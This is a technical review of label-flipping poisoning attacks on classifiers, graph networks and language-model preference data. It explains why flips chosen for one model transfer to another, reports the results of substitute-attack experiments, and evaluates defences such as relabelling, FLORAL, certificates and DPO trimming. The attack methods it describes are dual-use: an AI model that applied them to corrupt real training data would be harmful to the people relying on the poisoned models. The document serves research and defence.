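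Zhao's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Attack and Defense Techniques in Machine Learning Systems*, reprinted the three tables without adding clean or random baselines, new test data or error bars.

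## What explains transfer, and have later experiments confirmed it?

In the 2017 tables, flips chosen for one linear model often harm another, but Zhao and colleagues did not explain why. When C is small, the reason follows from the training objective.

### Why linear models agree when C is small

All three linear classifiers have weights of the form w = Σ α_i y_i x_i, with α_i = −C · L′(m_i). If C is small, the regulariser keeps w short, so every margin is close to zero and every α_i is close to −C · L′(0). The slope L′(0) is −1 for the hinge loss, −1/2 for the logistic loss and −2 for the squared loss. Therefore

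w ≈ kC Σ y_i x_i, with k = 1, 1/2 or 2

The three weight vectors differ in length but point in almost the same direction, and the length does not affect predictions. This assumes that the offset is treated as one more weight, as in the 2017 experiment. An attack replaces y_i with y′_i in all three formulas. For a given training set and test set, a small enough C makes the three models agree on every test input under every possible set of flips, except where the sum gives a score of exactly zero. The best flips against one model are then also the best against the other two.

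How small C must be depends on the loss. The SVM's weights equal C Σ y_i x_i exactly until some margin reaches 1. For the other two models, write s for Σ y_i x_i. The next term in the approximation gives

w ≈ kC (s − hC XᵀX s), with h = 1/4 for the logistic loss and 2 for the squared loss

As C grows from zero, the least-squares SVM therefore moves away from the common direction about eight times as fast as logistic regression. Two models with the same C are not equally regularised, which matters when comparing how well attacks transfer between them.

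The same sum, s, may explain why flips chosen for linear models did so much damage to naive Bayes in 2017. When the classes are equal in size, s points from one class's average to the other's, and naive Bayes also relies on the feature averages in each class.

In the six-point example, flipping the labels at 4 and −3 reverses all three classifiers at any C. At C = 1, w falls to −0.25 with the hinge loss, −0.05 with the logistic loss and −0.03 with the squared loss.

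### What breaks the agreement

With two features, the models can disagree completely. In this example, the training points are (1, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the test inputs are P = (4, 5) and Q = (1, 2). All five points have the true label +1, and the classifiers have no offset. The table shows which test inputs each classifier gets wrong after a single label flip.

| Flipped point | All three models, C = 0.01 | SVM, C = 1 | Logistic regression, C = 1 | Least-squares SVM, C = 1 |
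|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | None | None | None | None |
| (3, 0) | None | P | None | None |
| (0, 4) | P and Q | None | Q | Q |

At C = 0.01, the same flip is best against every model. At C = 1, only two flips do any harm, one to the SVM alone and the other to both of the other models.

The difference comes from how the losses treat points far from the boundary. On clean labels, (3, 0) has a margin of 3, so it has no effect on the SVM, which gives the first feature a weight of 1. The squared loss counts a margin of 3 as an error, so in the least-squares SVM the same point reduces that weight to 0.38. Flipping (0, 4) makes the weight of the second feature negative in both models, at about −0.25. A first weight of 1 is large enough to outweigh this at Q, but a weight of 0.38 is too small.

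The point (3, 0) had no effect on the SVM before its label was flipped. Flipping the label makes the point a support vector and changes the first weight from 1 to −0.33. In the least-squares SVM, the same flip changes that weight only from 0.38 to −0.19, which is too little to change either prediction.

Only the SVM caps a flipped point's coefficient at C, so as C grows and margins spread out, the same flipped points influence the two models by very different amounts.

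### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) proposed a more general explanation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, covering both evasion and availability poisoning. However, their poisoning attack adds points to the training set and adjusts their features instead of flipping labels.

The theory considers a small change δ to the features of a poisoned point. To a first approximation, this raises the victim's loss on clean validation data by the inner product of δ and the gradient of that loss. An attacker who knows the victim moves the point along this gradient. An attacker with a substitute moves it along the substitute's gradient instead. If the change has length ε, the increase in the victim's loss is about

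ε · S · R

S, the length of the victim's gradient, measures how vulnerable the victim is to any such attack. R, the gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and equals the share of the possible damage that the transferred attack causes.

Another measure, V, is the variance of the attacker's objective when the substitute is trained on different samples of similar data. If V is large, the attacker may be exploiting chance features of one sample that are absent from the victim's training data. S and V can be compared only between models trained by the same algorithm. R can be used to compare any substitutes, but an attacker who does not know the victim cannot measure it.

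The idea also applies to labels if we replace the gradient with a list of how much each flip would change the attacker's objective. With a small C, the lists for the three linear models are proportional, so their alignment is 1. But high alignment guarantees less for flips than for features, because the attacker cannot spread a small change over many labels. In the three-point example at C = 1, the SVM's and the least-squares SVM's lists of effects on the score of P have a cosine of 0.92, but the flip with the largest effect is (3, 0) for the SVM and (0, 4) for the least-squares SVM. Flipping (0, 4) lowers the SVM's score by less than half as much as flipping (3, 0) does.

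### Does the substitute have to resemble the victim?

Demontis and colleagues tested poisoning on images of the digits 8 and 9, with 500 training images, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The attacker knew the features but not the victim's training data, and trained a substitute model on similar data. The substitutes were linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (equivalent to the least-squares SVM) and SVMs with an RBF kernel, each in a weakly and a strongly regularised version. The victims were these eight models plus two random forests and three neural networks.

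The table gives the victim's test error when poisoned points made up 20% of the training set and the substitute and victim used the same learning algorithm. Without an attack, the victim's test error was between 3% and 5% in every case.

| Learning algorithm | Weak victim, weak substitute | Weak victim, strong substitute | Strong victim, weak substitute | Strong victim, strong substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
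| Linear SVM | 29% | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| RBF SVM | 42% | 10% | 4% | 13% |
| Logistic regression | 32% | 37% | 8% | 26% |
| Ridge | 30% | 34% | 25% | 30% |

("Weak" and "strong" refer to the amount of regularisation.)

Demontis and colleagues conclude that the best substitute for poisoning is usually about as complex as the victim, where a less regularised model counts as more complex. The SVM results fit this rule. They note an exception for logistic regression and ridge, where the strongly regularised substitute worked better against both strongly and weakly regularised victims. For evasion, they recommend strongly regularised substitutes whatever the victim.

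Alignment explains only part of the results. On the digits, it had a correlation of 0.65 with the similarity between the changes the attacker made with and without knowledge of the victim. The outcome that matters to an attacker is the victim's error under the transferred attack divided by its error under a direct attack, and alignment's correlation with this ratio was only 0.31. That is statistically significant, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. The correlation was also 0.31 in a second experiment on photographs of faces.

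One reason is that the direct attacks sometimes failed. Against the strongly regularised linear SVM, the direct attack raised the error only to 9%, while points computed for strongly regularised logistic regression raised it to 26%. In the 2017 experiment, too, flips chosen for another model sometimes did more damage than those chosen for the victim. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother substitute can lead the search to a better solution for the victim too.

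Variability mattered less than in evasion. For SVM substitutes on the digits, the versions with higher V even transferred better.

### Are linear substitutes better in general?

The 2017 experiment suggested that linear models make better substitutes than nonlinear ones, but the results of the digit experiment were mixed. The best substitutes on average were two linear models, strongly regularised logistic regression and ridge, which each raised the average error of the 13 victims to 17%. The worst was also linear, a strongly regularised SVM that raised it only to 6%. The two RBF SVMs raised it to 10% and 13%.

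The direction of transfer between linear and nonlinear models was also the opposite of that found in 2017. Points computed for the weakly regularised RBF SVM raised the error of the weakly regularised linear SVM to 37%, more than points computed for a linear SVM with the same settings. No linear substitute raised the error of that RBF SVM above 15%, while a substitute of the same kind raised it to 42%. On the faces, transfer was strong both ways. The same RBF substitute raised the linear SVM's error from 14% to 40%, and a linear substitute raised the RBF SVM's error from 14% to 38%.

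The two studies can be partly reconciled. Both found linear models among the most effective substitutes, and neither found that every linear model works well against every victim. The settings behind the 2017 transfer tables are unknown, so some of the apparent effect of linearity could be due to complexity. Demontis and colleagues used fairly small values of the kernel parameter γ, 0.01 for the digits and 0.001 for the faces, which may have made their RBF SVMs behave more like linear ones.

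The type of attack may also matter, since a label flipper cannot move a point to where the substitute is most sensitive. The recommendation to match the victim's complexity is therefore a reasonable guess for label flipping, but these experiments do not establish it. The evidence is uneven even for attacks that change features. On the face dataset, weakly and strongly regularised substitutes did not differ significantly in average transfer at 20% poisoning, which Demontis and colleagues attribute to the small training sets.

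The random forests and neural networks were much harder to harm. On the digits, no substitute raised a random forest's error above 6% or a neural network's above 12%. Demontis and colleagues suspect that such flexible models can fit outlying points without changing their predictions elsewhere. The damage was larger on the faces, where the random forests' error rose from about 22% to as much as 31%.

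### A later test with flips

The closest follow-up to the 2017 experiment is by Vasu, Seetharaman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers*. Their attacker also has the complete training set but does not know the victim's learning algorithm. The main version of the attack works as follows:

1. Train LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees, and calculate how steeply the loss of each training point changes with its prediction. A small gradient means that the model already fits the point well.
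2. Keep the points with the smallest gradients and a random sample of the others, together at most 50–70% of the data.
3. Choose flips among these points with ALFA's linear program, retrain a substitute on the new labels, and repeat.
4. Return the flips that caused the largest error on validation data.

Most of the candidates are therefore points that are easy for a good classifier to label, much as in the furthest-first rule. Vasu and colleagues point out that when every flip has the same cost, sorting gives the same answer as the linear program, and one version of their attack uses sorting instead.

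They tested five models, each as both substitute and victim, with 30% of the labels flipped. Three of the five data sets (Australian, Spambase and Skin) also appear in the 2017 experiment. The other two cover wines and banknotes. The table gives each victim's error rate, averaged over the five data sets.

| Flips chosen for | Logistic regression | SVM | Naive Bayes | Nearest neighbour | LightGBM |
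|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% | 35% | 40% | 37% | 31% |
| SVM | 23% | 36% | 24% | 34% | 28% |
| Naive Bayes | 33% | 31% | 44% | 32% | 30% |
| Nearest neighbour | 29% | 32% | 36% | 38% | 30% |
| LightGBM | 32% | 32% | 19% | 31% | 30% |

Logistic regression is the best substitute for each of the other four victims, which supports the 2017 recommendation. Its flips harm the SVM about as much as the SVM's own flips do, but flips chosen for the SVM harm logistic regression much less than its own do. On Skin, the SVM's flips left logistic regression's error at 7.6%, slightly below the 8.3% on clean labels.

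The SVM in this experiment may not have been linear, so the result may not show poor transfer between two linear models. Vasu and colleagues do not name its kernel, and the standard SVM in scikit-learn, the software library they used, has an RBF kernel by default. If they kept the default, the result matches the 2017 pattern of poor transfer from an RBF SVM to linear models.

The LightGBM column is probably not evidence of transfer. LightGBM's error is between 28% and 33%, close to the share of flipped labels, in 24 of the 25 combinations of substitute and data set. Vasu and colleagues do not state which points they measured the error on. If they used the training points, a model that memorises its training labels would produce this result. Memorisation would also explain the small differences between substitutes, which they take as a sign of good transfer.

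A separate experiment on malware detection gives better evidence that flips can harm LightGBM. It used 12,000 files from the public EMBER data set, and the attacker could flip 10% of the labels. The table shows the victims' errors on validation data.

| Flips chosen for | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbour | LightGBM | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 41.1% | 18.5% | 2.2% | 47.2% |
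| Logistic regression | 49.9% | 29.1% | 29.0% | 47.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 41.8% | 24.5% | 4.6% | 47.7% |
| LightGBM | 48.2% | 18.7% | 5.3% | 46.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 45.4% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Flips chosen for logistic regression raised LightGBM's error to 29%, far more than flips chosen for LightGBM itself. Surprisingly, logistic regression was the best substitute even though it misclassified 41% of the files without an attack. Its low accuracy may have led the attacker to concentrate the flips in one part of the data, where LightGBM learned them as a pattern, but Vasu and colleagues do not report where the flips fell. When projected gradient ascent (PGA), the 2017 method, chose the flips against logistic regression, LightGBM's error rose only to 7.8%, so the search method can matter as much as the choice of substitute.

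### Substitutes for combining crowd labels

Transfer also matters before training, when a crowdsourcing platform combines several workers' labels for each item. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls a few workers and decides which items they label and how, without knowing how the platform combines labels. These workers add false labels instead of flipping existing ones, but the attack is again a bilevel problem, solved against a substitute for the platform's method.

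Chen and colleagues computed attacks against four substitute methods and tested them on eight victim methods, using four real data sets. Two of the substitutes count votes, with or without weights. The other two, Dawid–Skene and ZenCrowd, use probability models to estimate how reliable each worker is. They recommend the probabilistic substitutes because attacks computed against them transfer well and their effect varies less between victims.

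Consistency across victims supports the recommendation better than average damage does. On one data set, attacks computed for majority voting overturned 45% of the correct labels on average across the eight victims, compared with 26% for the two probabilistic substitutes. But the majority-voting attacks overturned none when the victim was Dawid–Skene, which estimates workers' reliability and can expose those who disagree with the majority. An attack that succeeds against such a method usually works against majority voting too.

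### Linear and kernel substitutes for graph networks

More recent work on the transfer of label-flipping attacks concerns graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, use two kinds of substitute for a standard graph neural network. The first is the network without its non-linear steps, which is a linear classifier on features averaged over each node's neighbourhood. The second is the kernel model that describes an infinitely wide graph neural network.

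They train both substitutes with the squared loss, so the predictions are linear in the labels. Choosing which labels to flip then becomes an integer program that ordinary linear programming solves exactly, and it has a closed-form solution when the attacker switches labels between only two classes. The attack is exact for the substitute, so the only approximation is using the substitute in place of the victim. Unlike in the 2017 experiment, a poor result therefore cannot be due to a failed search.

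Lingam and colleagues report that flips chosen for one model can harm many others, and that their attacks lowered accuracy by up to about 8 points more than the strongest earlier one. They also found that previous studies had overstated the damage. Those studies had all trained the victim with default settings chosen for clean data and given it a clean validation set much larger than the training set. After Lingam and colleagues corrected these and other faults, the attacks were about 9% less effective on average. Tuning the victim over 20 settings on the poisoned data was enough to make one attack, previously considered among the best, no better than random flips when 5% or 15% of the labels were wrong. Transfer experiments that keep the victim's settings fixed, as most do, may overstate the danger in the same way.

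In *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026) applied two of these attacks to trained graph networks. The table gives the test accuracy of a graph network without a defence. "Kernel" is the attack based on the infinitely wide network and flips labels between two classes, while SMulti can flip labels among all the classes.

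| Citation network | Clean labels | Kernel, 10% flipped | Kernel, 30% flipped | SMulti, 10% flipped | SMulti, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.7% | 64.7% | 46.3% | 66.7% | 35.6% |
| Citeseer | 74.1% | 67.2% | 33.2% | 67.4% | 41.0% |
| PubMed | 79.4% | 69.4% | 35.2% | 74.3% | 49.9% |

All the poisoned results involve transfer, because the attacker never optimised against the trained network. They show that flips chosen for a simple substitute can badly damage a nonlinear victim if the substitute closely approximates it. Here, both models use the same links between nodes. But the main results include no random flips, so they do not show how much of the damage came from choosing the flips well.

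Bissessur and colleagues also attacked a citation network of about 169,000 papers. The graph was too large for the attacks to handle whole, so the team divided it into smaller pieces, chose flips for each piece separately and combined them. With 30% of the labels flipped, the kernel attack lowered accuracy from 71% to 47%, and SMulti lowered it to 21%. With 5% flipped, neither attack lowered accuracy by more than about three points. Flips chosen piece by piece can therefore still do serious harm, but in this case only when a large share of the labels was flipped.

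No one appears to have directly replicated the 2017 experiment. None of these later studies trains an SVM, logistic regression and a least-squares SVM on one another's flips and compares their accuracy on new data with the results for clean labels and random flips. The small-C derivation implies that the three models would agree under strong regularisation and diverge as C grows, but none of the studies varies C in a way that would test this with flipped labels.

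## Which defences hold against chosen flips?

Keeping the model secret gives limited protection against label flipping, because flips chosen to harm a substitute model can still harm the secret one. A defender can also clean the labels, change how the model trains, or use a classifier whose predictions come with a proof that a limited number of flips cannot change them. How well each defence works depends on what its designers assumed about the attacker.

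### The kernel correction assumes random flips

In 2011, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed a defence for SVMs that treats each label as if it had flipped independently with probability η. In its dual form, SVM training depends on the labels through the products y_i y_j K_ij. Random flips multiply the expected value of this product by (1 − 2η)² when i ≠ j, but leave it at K_ii when i = j, because any label times itself is 1. The defence trains the SVM on these expected values, which discourages large coefficients on points with a large K_ii.

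The table shows how this affects the trained weight in the six-point example under chosen flips, with C = 1 and no offset. Two of the six labels are flipped, so the matching value of η is 1/3. A negative weight reverses every prediction.

| Flipped points | Ordinary SVM | Corrected SVM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.31 |
| 4 and −3 | −0.25 | 1.55 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.5 | −0.15 |

The correction defeats the flips that do the most damage to an ordinary SVM. But it also makes the classifier depend more on the points at 1 and −1. Flipping both is harmless to an ordinary SVM but reverses every prediction of the corrected one. A test that uses only flips chosen for the ordinary SVM would miss this.

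In 2012, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert adapted ALFA to attack the corrected SVM directly.

### Relabelling assumes isolated flips

The defence by Paudice and colleagues cleans the labels before training. For each training point, it finds the k nearest other points and their most common label. If the share of these neighbours with that label reaches a threshold, the defence assigns the label to the point. The defender can repeat the process until no label changes.

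Relabelling points by a vote of their neighbours works well against flips far from the boundary. The genuine points there nearly all belong to one class, so they outvote an isolated flipped point. Near the boundary the classes mix, so the method may relabel genuine points. Paudice and colleagues expect these mistakes to affect both classes about equally and so do little harm.

In a test where greedy retraining chose 20 of the 100 training labels to flip, the defence undid nearly all the damage. Error was similar to that of a classifier trained on clean labels for the breast-cancer and spam data, and only slightly higher for digits. With no attack, the defence slightly increased the error. The threshold for relabelling was 0.5. With two classes, the majority label always reaches that share, so every training point took the majority label of its neighbours.

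The defender chose k using a validation set that the attacker could not alter. Paudice and colleagues consider a small trusted set reasonable for many applications, but theirs had 100 points, as many as the training set. A defender with that many trusted labels could have trained on them alone. The experiment would be more convincing with a much larger training set and the same 100 trusted points.

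Flipped points that lie close together are harder to correct, because the neighbours used to relabel each one then include others with the same false label. Paudice and colleagues left attacks with coordinated points for future work.

### FLORAL trains against a simulated attacker

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) proposed a defence called FLORAL in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*. It trains the model against a simulated attacker that flips labels. In earlier adversarial training, the attacker mostly altered the features.

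The method treats training as a game in which the learner moves first. The learner reveals the SVM's coefficients α_i, and the attacker then flips the labels of the k points with the largest coefficients. The learner chooses the coefficients to minimise the SVM's dual objective on the resulting labels. The attacker maximises the sum of the flipped points' coefficients instead of the learner's loss, so the two goals are not exactly opposite.

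The algorithm approximates this game as follows:

1. Rank the training points by their current coefficients and take the top B.
2. Choose k of these at random and flip their labels.
3. Take one gradient step on the dual objective with the new labels.
4. Move the coefficients to the nearest values that satisfy 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C and Σ α_i y′_i = 0.
5. Start the next round with a new set of flips.

In the experiments, B was twice k, and k ranged from 1% to 25% of the training set.

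Another attacker could do more damage than this simulated one. In the six-point example, the simulated attacker would start by flipping the clean SVM's only support vectors, the harmless pair 1 and −1, instead of the damaging pair 4 and −3. Bal and colleagues argue that flipping support vectors does more harm, and that flips far from the boundary are easy to spot. The 2012 experiments suggest that the first claim is wrong, since flipping the points nearest the boundary was the least effective strategy.

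FLORAL may also help by correcting flips already in the data. A flipped point deep on the wrong side of the boundary has the maximum coefficient C, so the simulated attacker is likely to select it and flip it back. Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL corrected 25–35% of the poisoned labels in this way.

The paper's main theorem is that the coefficients stay close to an equilibrium of the game and converge to it if training starts close enough and the step size is small enough. The proof relies on the attacker choosing the same flips whenever the coefficients are near the equilibrium. That fits an attacker who always takes the top k points, but the algorithm draws k points at random from a larger group, so its flips can keep changing. The theorem also does not bound the accuracy lost to an attack.

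The evidence for FLORAL is therefore mainly experimental. One test used Moon, an artificial data set of 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents. The attack flipped the labels of points far from the boundary of a linear classifier trained on clean labels. The table gives the final test accuracy of SVMs with an RBF kernel, averaged over five runs.

| Labels flipped | No defence | Kernel correction | Relabelling | FLORAL |
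|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| 5% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| 15% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 76.8% |

FLORAL lost almost no accuracy on clean labels and gained more than nine points when 15% or 20% of the labels were flipped. The kernel correction was usually worse than no defence. Relabelling hardly helped either, even though the flipped points were far from the boundary. The points farthest from the boundary in the Moon dataset probably lie next to one another, so many flipped points would have had flipped neighbours.

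The second test used 50,000 film reviews from IMDB. The SVM classified features from RoBERTa, a language model that Bal and colleagues had fine-tuned to recognise positive and negative reviews. With 40% of the labels flipped, RoBERTa's own accuracy fell to 77.2%, while FLORAL reached 86.4%. But an ordinary SVM on the same features reached 85.8%, so replacing RoBERTa's output layer with an SVM accounts for nearly all of the gain. Relabelling did much worse, at 70.6%.

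In both tests, the attacker chose the flips for another model, a linear classifier in the first and RoBERTa in the second. Bal and colleagues also report that FLORAL had higher accuracy than the other defences under ALFA, ALFA-tilt and greedy retraining, but acknowledge that it may do less well against other attacks. An adaptive attack would be a harder test, because the attacker would know the learner uses FLORAL and choose the flips that do the most damage after FLORAL training. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have defeated heuristic defences before.

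### Certificates assume only a budget

A certificate covers every set of flips within the budget, including flips chosen for another model and flips from attacks not yet invented. It is also valid when the attacker has already altered the data. Suppose the attacker flipped at most r labels, and a prediction would stay the same if any r or fewer labels in the altered data were changed. Restoring the true labels is one such change, so the classifier would have made the same prediction on clean data, though that prediction may still be wrong.

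*Randomised smoothing* gets such a guarantee by adding noise of its own. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Rosenfeld and colleagues consider a classifier that trains on many random versions of the data, each with every label flipped independently with probability q, and then takes a majority vote. An attacker who changes r labels shifts the distribution of these random versions only slightly. If the winning class has a share p of the votes, its victory is certain to survive as long as

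r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))]

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.99, the formula certifies four flips. To certify 100 flips at the same q, the losing side's share of the votes must be below about 10⁻³⁰, which is too small to establish with any practical number of random trainings.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear least-squares classifier on fixed features. Its score is a weighted sum of the labels, so the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for such sums, gives an upper limit on the probability that random flips reverse the prediction. The resulting guarantee is deterministic. The features must be obtained without using the labels under attack, for example from a network trained on different images.

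The guarantee was useful on Dogfish, which has 1,800 training images. An attacker who targeted each test image separately could change more than 99% of an undefended network's predictions with at most 23 flips for each image. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of the test images. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, half of the test predictions were correct and certified against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training labels.

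On the digits 1 and 7, the smoothed classifier had 94.5% accuracy without an attack, compared with 99.1% for the undefended one. Smoothing may not explain the whole difference, because the smoothed classifier used features learned from the other eight digits. More noise lowers the vote share needed to certify a given number of flips but also makes the votes less decisive. The best noise level q was therefore 0.0001 on Dogfish and 0.12 on CIFAR-10.

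The noise is mainly a tool for the proof. Uniform noise does not move the average least-squares boundary, so the vote usually agrees with an ordinary least-squares classifier. With two classes, the sorting method described earlier gives the exact number of flips needed to change that classifier's prediction.

*Partition ensembles*, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021, work with any type of classifier. The defender divides the training data into separate parts without looking at the labels, trains one classifier on each part, and takes a majority vote. A flipped label affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 600 of 1,000 classifiers vote for the winner and 250 for the runner-up, a gap of 350. Each vote that switches from the winner to the runner-up closes the gap by two, so the prediction withstands up to 175 flips if ties go to the original winner.

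This calculation assumes that a single flip can change any classifier's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. EnsembleCert, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, instead computes how many flips it would take to make each classifier vote for a given class, or a lower bound on that number. It then finds the combination of switched votes that changes the result with the fewest total flips. This is a form of the knapsack problem, solvable here in time that grows only with the square of the number of parts.

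For example, suppose seven of ten classifiers vote for the winner and three for the runner-up, and switching any vote takes 60 flips. The older method certifies the prediction against two flips. Under the same rule for ties, the attacker has to switch three votes, which takes 180 flips, so the prediction is actually safe against 179.

A defender can therefore use fewer parts and give each classifier more data. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 classifier learns from only 50 images. Using kernel regression with strong regularisation, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a median of 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On all ten MNIST digits, the medians were 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

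Fewer parts are not always better. With weak regularisation on CIFAR-10, the median grew almost in proportion to the number of parts. A weakly regularised classifier can change its vote after very few flips, so the older assumption is nearly correct for it. With an SVM whose C was small enough for exact certificates, the number of parts made little difference on CIFAR-10 until the ensemble became large.

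Sometimes it was best not to divide the data. On the digits 1 and 7, a single kernel-regression model still had a certified accuracy of almost 80% at a budget where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. Certified accuracy is the share of test predictions that are both correct and certified.

The medians include only test images that the model classifies correctly, so they do not measure how much a defence lowers clean accuracy. For an SVM, the small C required for exact certificates may lower accuracy somewhat. Computing the certificates takes from about five seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 50 parts to almost two minutes with 500.

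The exact results cover linear and kernel classifiers. For neural networks of ordinary width, EnsembleCert can use other certificates. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with linear networks, but computing each classifier's certificate was so demanding that they could use only a few parts.

### Defending preference data

The certificates above protect individual predictions. A language model trained on human preferences produces text, so a defender may instead want to limit how far an attack can move the whole model. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai propose a method for this, mainly for log-linear models. The defender must know an upper limit K on the number of flips, but not which labels are false.

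The method relies on the fixed vector by which each flip shifts the gradient in DPO. The length of that vector is

s_i = β ||v_i||

where v_i is the difference between the two answers' features. Flipping the label reverses v_i without changing its length, so an attacker cannot influence the scores. Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight.

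For Trim-K, let N be the number of comparisons, S the sum of the K highest scores, and δ the highest score among the comparisons that remain. For every set of at most K flips, the gradient differs from that of standard DPO on clean data by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first term bounds the error from discarding data, which occurs even without an attack. The second bounds the effect of flips among the remaining comparisons. If training stays within a bounded region, dividing their sum by a measure of the objective's curvature bounds how far the trained weights can move.

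This bound does not show that trimming is better than standard DPO. Under standard DPO, K flips can shift the gradient by at most S/N, and the bound for Trim-K contains S/N plus two other terms. The actual error from trimming can be much smaller than the bound if the discarded comparisons resemble the rest. Yang, Xu and Lai acknowledge that the methods cannot be ranked by their guarantee.

They tested the defences on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset with 30% of the labels flipped, which they call a severe stress test. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and one trained on clean labels. The divergence is zero when both models assign the same probabilities to the candidate answers. The second attack used the team's own BMP-A, and for it all three methods also included a regulariser that kept the weights near their reference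 values.

| Attack | Standard DPO | Soft-Trim-K | Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the highest-scoring comparisons | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
| BMP-A, all methods regularised | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.118 |

Trim-K is best suited to the first attack, because it removes the comparisons that the attacker targets. Against BMP-A, which aims for a particular model, trimming reduced the divergence by only 9% compared with regularisation alone.

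Trimming also discards useful data. In tests on three preference datasets, the regularised defences did better than standard DPO when the attacker flipped 20–30% of the labels, but when fewer were flipped, the defences could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee no longer holds if K is too low, while setting K too high discards more clean data than necessary.
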